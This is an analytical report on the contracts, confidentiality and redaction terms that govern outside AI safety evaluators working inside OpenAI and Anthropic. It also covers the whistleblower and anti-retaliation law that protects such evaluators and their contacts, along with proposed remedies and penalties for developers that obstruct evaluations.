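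- Goodfire will use its tools to study what happens inside models as they train. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks more like a contractor's than an evaluator's.

Apollo's terms give the most detail on confidentiality. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must go through OpenAI to follow up on anything confidential.

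OpenAI's promise not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable is valuable but harder to enforce than a list of categories. Much of the evidence for an embarrassing finding will also be confidential, and the terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. If OpenAI did so partly out of embarrassment, Apollo would struggle to show that embarrassment was the only reason. Apollo can at least explain to readers how the redaction weakens its case.

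The most unusual clause bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", an official statement confirming it. A sensible argument for this clause is that an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date, while an attestation commits the company to a statement that would be embarrassing, and in some cases illegal, to make falsely.

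But in the invented case, using the clause would put the contact under suspicion. She tells the evaluator that the developer supplied a weaker model. The evaluator cannot prove this from its own tests, so it asks the developer to attest to it. The request reveals that somebody has talked about the swap, and since few employees knew, it may reveal who. If the developer declines, the evaluator can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That would give readers reason to be suspicious, but it would not protect the contact.

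### The criticism and OpenAI's reasons

All three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed said the terms retreat from Altman's September promise of employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, they all object that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants hidden. Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", in a post quoted by NPR. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

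The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but others who do not share it raised the same concerns. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz noted that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators.

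OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that evaluators helped develop them. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

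These are fair reasons for starting small, but they do not explain why Altman promised more. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord but did not mention his pledge. The assessments could still find serious problems, and METR's freedom to choose what to look for in a very large training run is worth having. However, OpenAI concedes in a footnote quoted by Mowshowitz that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

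### What the evaluators had asked for

In September 2026, a group of evaluators published an open letter with their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to developers, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. On 14 October, METR proposed private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

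Private interviews would be a significant change from the July pilot on OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times reported that the two outside researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but an employee is unlikely to say something awkward in front of an escort.

The table compares the evaluators' requests with the two most detailed agreements.

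| Subject | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | What evaluators requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Broad access (open letter) |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves; OpenAI must be involved with others | Private interviews (METR) |
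| Control of findings | No veto for Anthropic | Apollo reaches its own conclusions but needs attestation or independent proof to use staff remarks | Independent control (open letter) |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Openness about redactions (METR) |
| Telling readers | METR may dispute redactions publicly | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Openness about redactions and access limits (METR) |

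Anthropic's agreement with METR nearly meets the evaluators' requests on publication. Protection from retaliation is harder to find in the announced terms of either agreement, and a right to publish is of limited use to an organisation that expects to lose its access if it publishes.

### What a redaction statement can reveal

The redaction statement at the top of METR's reports works as a very limited reporting channel. It lets the evaluator disclose that important confidential information was left out, without revealing that information, so regulators, journalists and legislators know what to ask for.

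METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction in the text of METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack. In the statement at the top, METR told readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. Because METR routinely publishes such a statement, a change in it is informative. Some internet companies use the same principle in a "warrant canary", a regular notice that they have received no secret demand for data, which they stop publishing when they receive one.

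The line did change in November, when METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions to its report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR concluded in the report that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the passages missing from the public version include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers know that they have to take this alarming conclusion partly on trust.

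An analysis of research bottlenecks doesn't obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. The full list of categories may be longer, or older terms may have applied, since METR had been working on the investigation for several months. Either way, the case shows why an evaluator needs the right to dispute a redaction as well as the right to mention it.

Evaluators can also review the developer's own documents, so the public knows that someone outside the company has read the parts withheld from publication. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of another Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public one. METR tries to mark where such private evidence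 informed its judgement.

A redaction statement covers only what the evaluator saw. In the invented case, the nonprofit could truthfully write that the developer had removed nothing important, because the developer had deceived it before there was a report to redact. The statement also does not cover changes of tone. METR disclosed that it had edited the August report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR stood by its conclusions, but someone who read only the redaction statement would not have known about the edits or the worry.

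A contract can also prohibit the statement itself, as the July pilot's terms did. Readers then cannot tell whether a summary has one trivial redaction or fifty serious ones.

### Rule 21F-17 and contracts that discourage reports

The law sometimes overrides confidentiality terms when someone reports to an authority rather than publishing. The best-developed rule of this kind is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011. It begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule.

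The words "any action to impede" mean that a company can break the rule just by writing a clause, even if the clause never stopped anybody. The SEC established this in its first case, against the engineering company KBR in 2015. KBR had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of any employee the statement had kept from reporting, or of any time KBR had enforced it. KBR still paid $130,000 and added a sentence telling employees that they could go to the authorities without permission.

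This approach suits the problem well because an employee who reads the warning and decides to keep quiet leaves no record. A regulator that had to find her first would rarely win a case.

The rule also protects people who do not work for the company. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements it had asked some clients to sign when it paid them more than $1,000. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC on their own initiative. Like those clients, the researcher has a contract or confidentiality duty but no job at the company, so he could rely on Rule 21F-17 where most whistleblower laws would not protect him.

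His report would have to concern securities law, however. If the developer told investors that an outside evaluator had found its model safe, but the result came from a different model, he could reasonably suspect that the developer had misled them. He probably couldn't if it had told only its users. The rule also protects an "individual", so the evaluator organisation would again have to rely on one of its staff.

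California's SB 53 has an anti-gag rule that is better matched to AI risks. It forbids a large developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting catastrophic dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority. But the rule protects only the employees covered by the rest of the act, so it probably does not help the researcher. The most useful law for AI evaluators would apply the broad wording of the SEC's rule, "no person" and "any action", to the dangers that SB 53 covers.

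### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the policy and released most former employees from the promise. As in the KBR case, the clause did not need to be enforced to have an effect, because a former employee only had to weigh the value of the equity against the value of speaking.

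The following month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously. The group asked developers to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024). OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee that included board members.

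In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. If true, this is close to the conduct for which the SEC penalized KBR. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

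### Trade secrets in a confidential report

An evaluator who wants to report a swapped model may have to describe how the model performs or how the developer trained it, information that could be a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who sues over retaliation may also use the secret in court if they file any document containing it under seal.

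The immunity is broader than many whistleblower protections because it does not depend on employment. The researcher could describe the model's architecture to California's attorney general without committing trade secret theft. It has four limits that matter to him:

- He must suspect a violation of law, and a broken promise to an evaluator may not be one.
- He must report to an American authority. The EU AI Office does not qualify.
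- He gets no licence to break into systems or take documents by other unlawful means.
- He is immune under trade secret law only, so the developer could still try to sue for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract against a proper report to an authority.

European law gives more protection on the last point. Under the Whistleblower Directive, people who qualify for protection are not liable for violating a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law that the directive covers.

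### Researchers who have no agreement

Many people who test AI models have no access agreement. They buy an ordinary subscription and accept the standard terms of service, as Reid Southen did before Midjourney banned him. Safety testers have to try to make a model misbehave, which those terms usually prohibit.

In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI developers to allow safety checks. They argued that rules against misuse deterred testers, who feared bans or lawsuits, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney could all prohibit safety testing, and researchers often had no formal way to appeal a suspension, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*. A banned researcher can lose more than one project, because the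 same account may support all of his or her other work on AI.

The researchers proposed that developers protect good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue over such research, and under a technical one, they would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The second promise is harder to keep, because a company's automated systems cannot easily distinguish a researcher asking about nerve gas from someone who intends to use it. The accompanying paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that developers could offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

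Developers have adopted more of the legal part than the technical part. By 2024 several, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had promised not to sue people who reported security flaws under their rules. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety. But Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose results embarrassed either company had to trust it to judge fairly.

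In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacles to the research were companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not remove.

### Clauses for a protective agreement

A good access agreement would cover the following points.

- **The model.** The developer identifies the exact version it supplies, confirms in writing how it differs from the version its own engineers use, and keeps the connection records for at least a year.
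- **Time.** The evaluator gets a minimum number of working days, and the developer replaces any it loses to outages or late delivery.
- **Staff.** Evaluators may interview employees in private, without telling the developer whom they spoke to. Attestation is available to strengthen a finding but is not a condition of publishing it.
- **Findings.** The evaluator decides what to conclude and publish. The developer has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors and request redactions, and its silence counts as consent.
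- **Redactions.** The developer may redact only information in a closed list of categories, gives a reason each time and accepts a paraphrase where one would protect the secret. An expert whom both sides chose in advance settles disputes quickly.
- **Notice to readers.** The evaluator may always disclose that redactions or limits on access exist and how they affect its conclusions.
- **Authorities.** Nothing in the agreement restricts a confidential report to a public authority, in any country, by the organisation or its staff. Neither needs permission or has to warn the developer.
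- **Records.** The evaluator may keep a dated index of the evidence it saw, under suitable security, after its access ends.
- **Ending access.** The developer may not shorten, end or refuse to renew access because of a finding or a report, or press the evaluator to remove a member of staff. It gives written reasons if it ends the agreement, and the evaluator may finish and publish the work in progress.

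Developers could reasonably object to some of these terms. Unrecorded interviews make it harder to trace a leak. A reporting clause that covers every country might let secrets reach a hostile government, so a list of named authorities may be a better compromise. Developers will resist the clause on ending access the most, because it limits their main source of leverage.

METR can bargain for such clauses because Anthropic wants to be associated with METR. If a small evaluator asks for all nine, the developer may choose a less demanding one. That is a good reason for evaluators to agree on a standard contract, or for a legislature to write one.

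## Proving retaliation and repairing the harm

Even if a developer has promised not to end access because of a finding, an evaluator that loses access has to show that the finding was the reason. An employee who loses her job after making a report has the same problem. The developer holds the records of its own decision, so the result often depends on who has to prove what, and how convincingly.

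### The stages of a claim

Suppose the developer in the invented case publishes the flattering result it got with the weaker model. The contact tells California's attorney general and her own director that this was a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A month later, the developer fires her for mishandling confidential information because she had discussed test schedules with the evaluator on a messaging app it had not approved.

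To win a retaliation claim, a fired evaluator must show that her report was protected, which requires that she had reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law. She must also show that the developer knew about the report, that the developer harmed her, and that the report and the harm were connected. The developer can then defend itself by proving that it would have fired her even without the report. Dismissal is a harm, so the dispute would mostly be about whether it was connected to the report and whether the developer can prove its defence.

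### Murray v. UBS

The leading American case on these two points involved a man whose job resembled an evaluator's. Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities for clients of the bank UBS, and regulations required him to work independently of the bank's traders. According to *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court, he told his supervisor in December 2011 that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports. He complained again in January. Two days earlier, despite having given Murray a strong performance review, the supervisor had suggested that UBS dismiss him or move him to the trading desk, where he would not have to be objective. The desk would not take him, and UBS fired him about a month later.

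Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the contributing-factor test. A whistleblower has to show that the report more likely than not played some part in the harm. The employer can still win if it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This means showing that its account is highly probable, which is much harder than meeting the whistleblower's standard.

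During deliberations, the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who contributed to it, even by not fighting for Murray. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about his reports had affected the decision because of them. Under that approach, the contact could win even if the executive who signed her dismissal had never heard of her report, as long as her director knew about it and pushed for the dismissal because of it.

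The jury found for Murray. He received $653,300 in back pay, $250,000 for non-economic harm and about $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, according to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation, Part One*. The appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the jury had not been required to find that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employer can be liable even if it meant well, as long as the report contributed to its decision. For instance, a manager might think the whistleblower would be happier in a job without regulated duties. A developer may likewise sincerely believe that moving an awkward employee away from evaluators is best for everyone.

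Murray then lost his award again. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In February 2025 the Second Circuit ruled two to one that this definition was too broad, because the report must have helped cause the dismissal. As the court's example showed, a report might lead a company to consult a lawyer before firing a whistleblower without affecting its decision to fire him. The dissenting judge thought no reasonable juror would have been misled. Murray's request for another Supreme Court hearing, the *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025), counted eight other appeals courts that use the broader definition. The Supreme Court refused the request in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), almost fourteen years after UBS fired him.

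The disagreement should not matter much to the contact, who says her report helped cause her dismissal. The rest of the test is widely used. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws apply it. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 2022 for reports under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, as Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *New Year, New Rebuttable Presumption* explains. SB 53 also uses it, and the federal AI bill would too.

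### Presumptions in California and Europe

California has made retaliation easier to prove in some cases. Since January 2024, SB 497 has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 497* (2023), the employee then needs to show only that the employer knew about the act and took action against her. The employer must give evidence of a legitimate reason. If it does, she has to show that the reason is a pretext.

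It is not entirely clear that whistleblowers benefit from the presumption. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) describes it as covering section 1102.5, but the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 497* (2023) mentions it only for two other sections. One of these, section 98.6, also protects conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, according to the text on FindLaw, so the contact could probably use the presumption for her report of a false statement. If she had reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law, she would have to rely on SB 53. Its whistleblower sections are in a separate chapter, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* shows, and the presumption may not extend to them.

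The EU Whistleblower Directive is more generous to whistleblowers. Under Article 21, a person only has to establish that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, however much time has passed, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". According to the preamble, the employer should also show that its action was not linked in any way to the report. An employer that claims it did not know about the report would have to prove that.

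### A dismissal for mishandling information

Suppose a judge has heard the evidence about the contact. He is satisfied that her report played some part in the dismissal, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer would have fired her for using the app even without the report. Judges don't usually put figures on such questions, but a figure makes the effect of each standard easier to see. The table starts with the stricter test that federal courts use for claims of retaliation for reporting workplace discrimination.

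| Standard | What the contact must show | What the developer must show | Likely result at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But-for" test | She would have kept her job if she had not reported | Nothing, unless she shows this | She loses |
| Contributing-factor test | The report played some part | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway | She wins |
| Contributing-factor test with California's presumption | The developer knew, and fired her within 90 days | A legitimate reason, then the same clear and convincing evidence | She wins, and needs less evidence of the connection |
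| EU directive | She reported and suffered a detriment | Duly justified grounds, unconnected with the report | She probably wins |

If the judge put the chance at 95%, the developer would probably win under all three American standards. The contact might still win in Europe, because the preamble's wording hardly allows a dismissal made partly in response to a report. National courts would have to decide how literally to read it.

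An American whistleblower can prove that retaliation contributed to an employer's actions and still get nothing. *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* (Borkenheim, 2025) describes the case of a Los Angeles deputy sheriff. The jury found that his protected report had contributed to the county's actions against him, which included a suspension, but that the county would have taken the same actions anyway. He received no damages, and in July 2025 an appeals court held that he could not recover his legal fees either.

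The developer's records could move the judge's estimate far from 60%. As in the OpenAI dispute, much would depend on when the inquiry began and how the company treated others who did the same. The security team's log and the disciplinary files should show these. Messages between her director and the personnel department might mention the report, or show that they decided to dismiss her before they chose a reason. The director's phone might show that he used the app with the evaluator too.

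The contact would need a court or an agency to obtain most of these for her. The presumption helps most here. SB 497's sponsors argued that employers had an incentive to stall investigations because they knew workers lacked the evidence to prove retaliation.

The burden of proof also decides who loses when evidence is missing. If the contact's messages had disappeared automatically, as some of the dismissed OpenAI researchers' messages did, the uncertainty would weaken the developer's defence under the contributing-factor test. The developer could fairly reply that the contact was responsible for the missing messages. Judges can also count missing evidence against either side if that side destroyed it and should have kept it.

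### Real leaks and opportunistic claims

Employers worry that someone who expects to lose her job will file a report to make herself harder to fire. The tests deal with this fairly well, because her belief must have been reasonable and a developer that had already decided to dismiss her can produce a dated record of that decision. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's example, an employee caught stealing the day after a protected complaint would benefit from the presumption, but her employer could easily rebut it. The EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

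A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the presumption because courts already consider timing. It argued that a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint may be weak evidence of retaliation if, for example, the employee received a pay rise in between. This is a good reason to let employers rebut the presumption, as SB 497 does. It is harder to decide who should pay for weak claims. Ganz and Koch want winning employees, but not winning employers, to recover their legal fees. Few employees could risk suing a large developer without that rule, but it leaves the developer paying for its own defense even when a claim fails.

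The contributing-factor test is least fair to an employer that is probably right but can't prove it convincingly. A developer may have good evidence, short of clear and convincing, that an employee leaked details of how it trains its models. If her recent protected report also influenced the decision to fire her, the firing could be unlawful. While it investigated, the developer could remove her access to its secrets and keep her on full pay, if it treated other suspected leakers the same way. Its defence would also be much easier if it had already published clear rules on contact with outsiders and enforced them consistently.

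Lowering the developer's burden of proof would help honest employers, but also those that search an employee's phone for a reason to dismiss her. Most people who work closely with evaluators have probably broken some rule on communication, so a determined employer would often find a violation.

### Back pay and unvested equity

Under the federal AI bill, an employee who wins her case would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

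This may still leave out much of what she lost, because AI companies pay their staff heavily in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. They think an employee could probably recover vested equity, but the law on unvested equity is unsettled. Some courts have awarded damages for lost stock options, while others have called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

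Suppose the contact earned $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 a year in vesting shares, valued at their grant price. She wins after two years without finding other work, by which time she has lost $560,000 in salary and $560,000 in shares at the grant price. The table leaves out interest, tax and legal fees.

| | If the share price has not changed | If the share price has tripled |
|---|---|---|
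| Her actual loss | $1.12 million | $2.24 million |
| Award if the court ignores the shares | $1.12 million | $1.12 million |
| Award if it counts the shares once, as damages | $1.68 million | $2.80 million |
| Award if it counts the shares as back pay and doubles them | $2.24 million | $4.48 million |

If the price stays flat, doubling her salary happens to cover her whole loss even if the court ignores the shares. If the price triples, the same award covers half. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy might cover only 20 to 30% of the harm. That would take an even steeper rise or a larger grant, and both have been common enough at AI companies to make this a serious concern. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to state that back pay includes equity. Congress should also specify the date on which courts value the shares, because the table shows that the date can matter as much as the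 doubling.

Courts normally deduct new earnings from back pay, so a skilled engineer who quickly finds another job could receive little for lost salary. The shares would then make up most of her claim.

### Visas and interim relief

Money that arrives after two years is of limited use to someone who has already had to leave the country. Many AI company employees are in the United States on employer-sponsored visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers. If the contact is one of them, she would generally have up to 60 days after her dismissal to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave.

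Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing or failing to renew an employee's immigration sponsorship because of a report should count as retaliation. An employee who made a credible, documented case would receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. Ganz and Koch would instead grant temporary lawful presence if there was reasonable cause to believe that the conduct she reported took place. That test seems wrong, because a reasonable but mistaken report still deserves protection and the developer may be withholding evidence of the conduct.

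The simplest way to protect her salary, shares and visa together is to keep her employed while the case continues. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court to order this. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the whistleblower rules. When deciding whether temporary relief is just, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. The developer can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

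The US Mine Act, which Gitau and colleagues cite as a precedent, makes temporary reinstatement even easier to get. A miner who suffers retaliation for a safety complaint can go to the labor secretary. If the secretary finds that the claim is not frivolous and requests reinstatement, an independent commission must order the miner reinstated immediately until the case ends. The miner does not have to show that the claim will probably succeed. Congress accepted that some mine operators would temporarily employ people with weak claims, because miners who fear losing their wages may not report a danger.

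An AI developer has a better reason than a mine operator to object to reinstating an employee, since an employee who leaks can quickly do lasting damage. In mining cases, the two sides sometimes compromise by agreeing that the miner will be paid without returning to work. The evaluator's contact could keep her income under the same arrangement, but the evaluator would lose the employee most willing to answer its questions.

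### When a developer does not renew access

Now suppose the developer takes no action against the contact but lets the nonprofit's access agreement expire. Current American law would give the nonprofit no claim, so assume that Congress has extended the contributing-factor test to evaluators and made retaliatory non-renewal unlawful.

The nonprofit could easily prove that the developer knew about a published finding. It would have more trouble proving that the finding led the developer not to renew the agreement, because the agreement was due to end anyway. If the nonprofit reported the swapped model in October and the agreement expired in April, a 90-day presumption of retaliation would run out in January, so the developer could avoid it by waiting for the agreement to expire. For evaluators, the presumption should cover the next renewal decision after a report, whenever that comes.

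The developer might say it was unhappy with the quality of the nonprofit's work. This defence is harder to assess than the one about the messaging app, because the finding is part of the work being criticised. A developer should be free to drop an evaluator that makes careless errors, but it should be able to identify them and show that it raised them before it saw the conclusion. A judge would also want to know whether the developer had budgeted for renewal before the finding, whether it renewed its other evaluators, and whether it gave the same work to someone else. A developer that closed the whole programme for lack of money would have a strong defence.

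Even a nonprofit that won would get little from the usual remedies. One that takes no payment from the developer has no back pay to recover, and doubling nothing doesn't help. A court could order the developer to reinstate the agreement, but by then it might have released or retired the model. Lawmakers would have to provide remedies that suit an evaluation:

- **Restored access.** The developer gives the nonprofit the time it lost, with the promised version of the model or, if that no longer exists, its successor. Courts dislike supervising two parties that distrust each other, so an independent expert might have to settle disputes about what the developer owes.
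- **Completion by someone else.** If the relationship has broken down, another evaluator that the developer did not choose finishes the work. The public gets the result, though the nonprofit does not get its place back.
- **Publication.** The court releases the nonprofit from its duty of confidentiality as far as it needs to publish the finding, with redactions for real security risks. This is cheap and quick, and a resentful developer has little opportunity to obstruct it.
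- **Replacement funding.** If six staff had four months of work planned at $20,000 each per month, the nonprofit has lost a $480,000 project. The developer should pay through a court or an independent fund, so that the nonprofit does not become financially dependent on the company it criticised.

The EU directive offers some support for this approach. Its preamble lists restoring a cancelled contract as a possible remedy, alongside reinstatement and compensation for future losses. It does not mention finishing an interrupted evaluation or publishing its results.

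Some of these remedies will be worthless unless a court acts early. The court could extend the nonprofit's access until it decides the case, much as SB 53 allows courts to protect an employee's job, but the developer might resist giving an opponent in a lawsuit months of access. An order to preserve the tested model and its connection records would be much less intrusive. Without the model and records, the nonprofit might never be able to prove the swap or repeat the test.

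## Penalties for companies that obstruct or retaliate

Restoring the nonprofit's access or paying the contact's lost salary repairs the harm to them, but it may leave the developer better off than if it had behaved honestly, because compensation is based on the victim's loss rather than on what the developer gained by swapping the model. Gitau and colleagues point out that a $600,000 payout is negligible for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. The payout would equal 0.01% of that budget.

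Lawmakers need separate penalties for obstructing an evaluation and for retaliating against someone who reports a problem, because a developer can do either without the other. If a developer swaps the model being evaluated and nobody notices, it misleads the public without retaliating against anyone. If it fires an employee over a report that turns out to be mistaken, the evaluation was still honest, but her colleagues have learned to keep quiet. Most AI laws and bills so far punish only one of these offences. Either penalty can take the developer's gain into account.

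### Fines for obstructing an evaluation

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement the law forbids, failing to report a safety incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework.

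Obstructing an evaluator is not a listed violation, but supplying a weaker model than the company's engineers use might qualify in two ways. Publishing the flattering result could be a false statement. Supplying the weaker model would also violate the company's framework if the framework promised evaluators the same model. Because that violation depends on what the framework promises, developers have a reason to promise evaluators as little as possible. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

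Under the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, a very large developer that denied an IVO timely access to records, staff or systems could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the same maximum penalty for breaking the bill's transparency rules, which also guarantee access for the annual compliance auditors of a wider group of developers. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court to order access.

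The bill's list of violations that lead to fines oddly omits the duties to keep the materials behind an IVO's report for five years and to show them to the government on request. If a developer destroyed the connection records from a swapped test, the attorney general could seek a court order under the bill but not a fine, and an order would be little use once the records were gone.

The bill's future is uncertain. In September it was still waiting for a hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As introduced, it would override state rules on outside audits and risk disclosure, probably including much of SB 53. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November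 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently withholds access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The same maximum applies to giving misleading information in response to a formal request. The fine protects only official evaluations. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry these out, so an outside evaluator such as METR would be covered if the Commission appointed it, but not if it worked under a private agreement.

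The EU's Digital Services Act has the best wording on interference. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, they must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and must refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The ban on undue influence covers conduct that a duty to give access would not, such as hinting that the auditor's contract will be renewed only if its conclusions are favorable.

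In December 2025 the Commission also used the act to fine X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The act does not cover AI models as such, but an AI law could copy Article 37 almost word for word.

### Penalties for retaliation

California cannot use SB 53's fines to punish a developer for retaliation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put the whistleblower rules in the Labor Code and the fines in the Business and Professions Code, and the list of violations that can be fined does not include retaliation. California could fine a developer up to $1 million for a false safety statement. If the developer fired the employee who exposed the statement, and she sued under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, it could owe her damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

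The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalise anyone who retaliates against a reporter, hinders a report, brings vexatious proceedings against a reporter or reveals a reporter's identity, but it lets each state set the amounts. In Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, a conviction for retaliation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 and two years in prison. These penalties are a serious threat to an individual manager, but the fine is too small to be much of a threat to a large developer.

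The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, listed whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as independent verification. The July bill that grew out of it, the FRONTIER Act, kept independent verification but dropped the whistleblower protections. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require employers that retaliate to compensate the whistleblower, but would not fine the employers.

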